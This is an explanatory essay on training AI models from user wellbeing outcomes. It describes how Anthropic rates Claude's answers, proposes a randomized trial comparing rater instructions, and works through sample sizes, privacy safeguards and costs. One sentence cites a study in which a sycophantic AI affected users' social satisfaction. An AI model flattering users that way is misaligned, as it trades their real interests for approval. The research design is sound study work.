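This resembles rating by an informed advisor, except that the advisor is an AI and the standard is the company's own document. It doesn't use users' later judgments. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show how people acted on the advice, and suggests interviewing them afterwards. Under a privacy notice, Anthropic can combine interview answers with summaries of how people use Claude, compare a person's answers over time, and use them for "research and improvements". The notice doesn't specify whether that includes training on people's later views of particular responses from Claude.

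Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published in December, found that how Claude users approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their well-being than how much they used it. The company surveyed 2,192 people in March, followed up with 624 of them in September, and matched their survey responses to usage data (Faisal, *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, 2026). Anthropic can therefore connect later reports with earlier use. But these links don't show which of Claude's answers helped, and people who are doing well may find it easier to use AI deliberately. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it trains models on judgments users make weeks or months later.

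### A trial of rater instructions

A randomized trial could test whether a different instruction to raters leaves users better off. It would have five steps:

1. Collect pairs of answers to real questions about personal decisions, and randomly assign raters to one of four instructions. They could choose the better answer as usual, choose the one likelier to leave the user better off in a year, describe an ordinary Wednesday before choosing, or judge as the informed user with a fact sheet.
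2. Train a separate preference model on each group's choices, using the same method and the same number of comparisons.
3. Have one assistant write 16 answers to each new question, and let each preference model select its favorite. This is cheaper than training four assistants and keeps everything except the ratings the same.
4. Recruit people who face a real decision, and randomly assign each of them to receive the answer selected by one of the models, without telling them which.
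5. Survey all of them after four and twelve weeks, including those who ignored the answer.

The researchers should choose one main outcome in advance, such as progress toward the person's own goals. They should also measure regret and well-being, and have experts check the answers for mistakes users might never discover. Simulated outcomes could form a fifth set of instructions if the simulator had already passed a test against real results.

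The number of users depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For two equal groups, the usual formula is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

Here n is the number of people in each group and d is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d. For a d of 0.2, n is 15.68/0.04, or about 390. If 30% drop out, the researchers need to recruit about 560 people per group.

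Comparing three new instructions with the usual one creates three chances of a false positive. A simple correction for this raises the requirement to about 525 people per group, so a trial with four groups and 30% dropout would need to recruit about 3,000 people.

Expecting a difference of 0.2 may be optimistic. Ibrahim and colleagues found an effect of about that size on social satisfaction after three weeks with a sycophantic AI instead of a neutral one, and changing an instruction to raters will probably alter the answers much less. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570 people in each group, and detecting 0.05 takes about 6,270.

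The researchers could enroll fewer people by including only those whose questions lead the preference models to select different answers. The models will often select the same answer, and then there is no benefit to detect. If two models differ on 40% of questions and the better choice helps by 0.2 on those, the average benefit across all questions is only 0.08, which takes 2,450 people in each group to detect. Restricting enrollment would bring that number back to about 390. The result would then apply only to questions where the selections differ, but those are the ones where the instruction matters.

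Chance differences between raters can also affect the results. If only one group of raters receives each instruction, an unusually thoughtful group could make its instruction look better than it is. Researchers could roughly estimate how much results vary between groups by recruiting two separate groups for each instruction and training a preference model on each group's judgments.

Researchers have already run smaller trials that followed AI users for several weeks. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness by an estimated 0.10, and by an estimated 0.16 when measured two weeks after people resumed using AI. The two estimates may differ only by chance, but they are a reason to measure more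 than once. Participants mostly used AI for practical tasks, and some asked other people for help during the break, an effect that ratings of individual answers would have missed.

### Privacy and cost

To ask someone about an answer three months after they received it, a developer has to keep a link between the person and the conversation. A question about quitting a job can reveal debts, illness or a dispute with a named manager, who never agreed to take part. The developer could store only a random code, the model version and the first rating, and let the user open the old conversation from their own account when the survey arrives. People who had deleted the conversation would drop out of the sample, but that is better than keeping their conversations against their wishes.

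The BITE browser extension offers a good model for consent. Gebreegziabher and colleagues kept browsing history on the user's computer and asked to see it only when a second rating came due. The request showed the exact period it covered, and the user could refuse. Asking at that point is fairer than seeking broad permission at the start, because by then the user knows what has happened and what the data would reveal. However, people with the most sensitive problems may be the most likely to refuse, and weighting can't fully correct for their absence.

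In a trial like the one above, following up with users would probably cost more than careful rating. Suppose raters earn $20 an hour and make 10,000 comparisons under each instruction. Each set would cost about $3,300 at one minute per comparison and about $33,000 at ten minutes. Paying 3,000 participants $40 each would cost $120,000, not counting staff time and expert checks. A developer could spend less by following up with 2,000 users of each new model at $10 per user, for a total of $20,000 per model. That sample would be large enough to discover that users of style A later regret it, but not to detect an improvement of 0.05 standard deviations.
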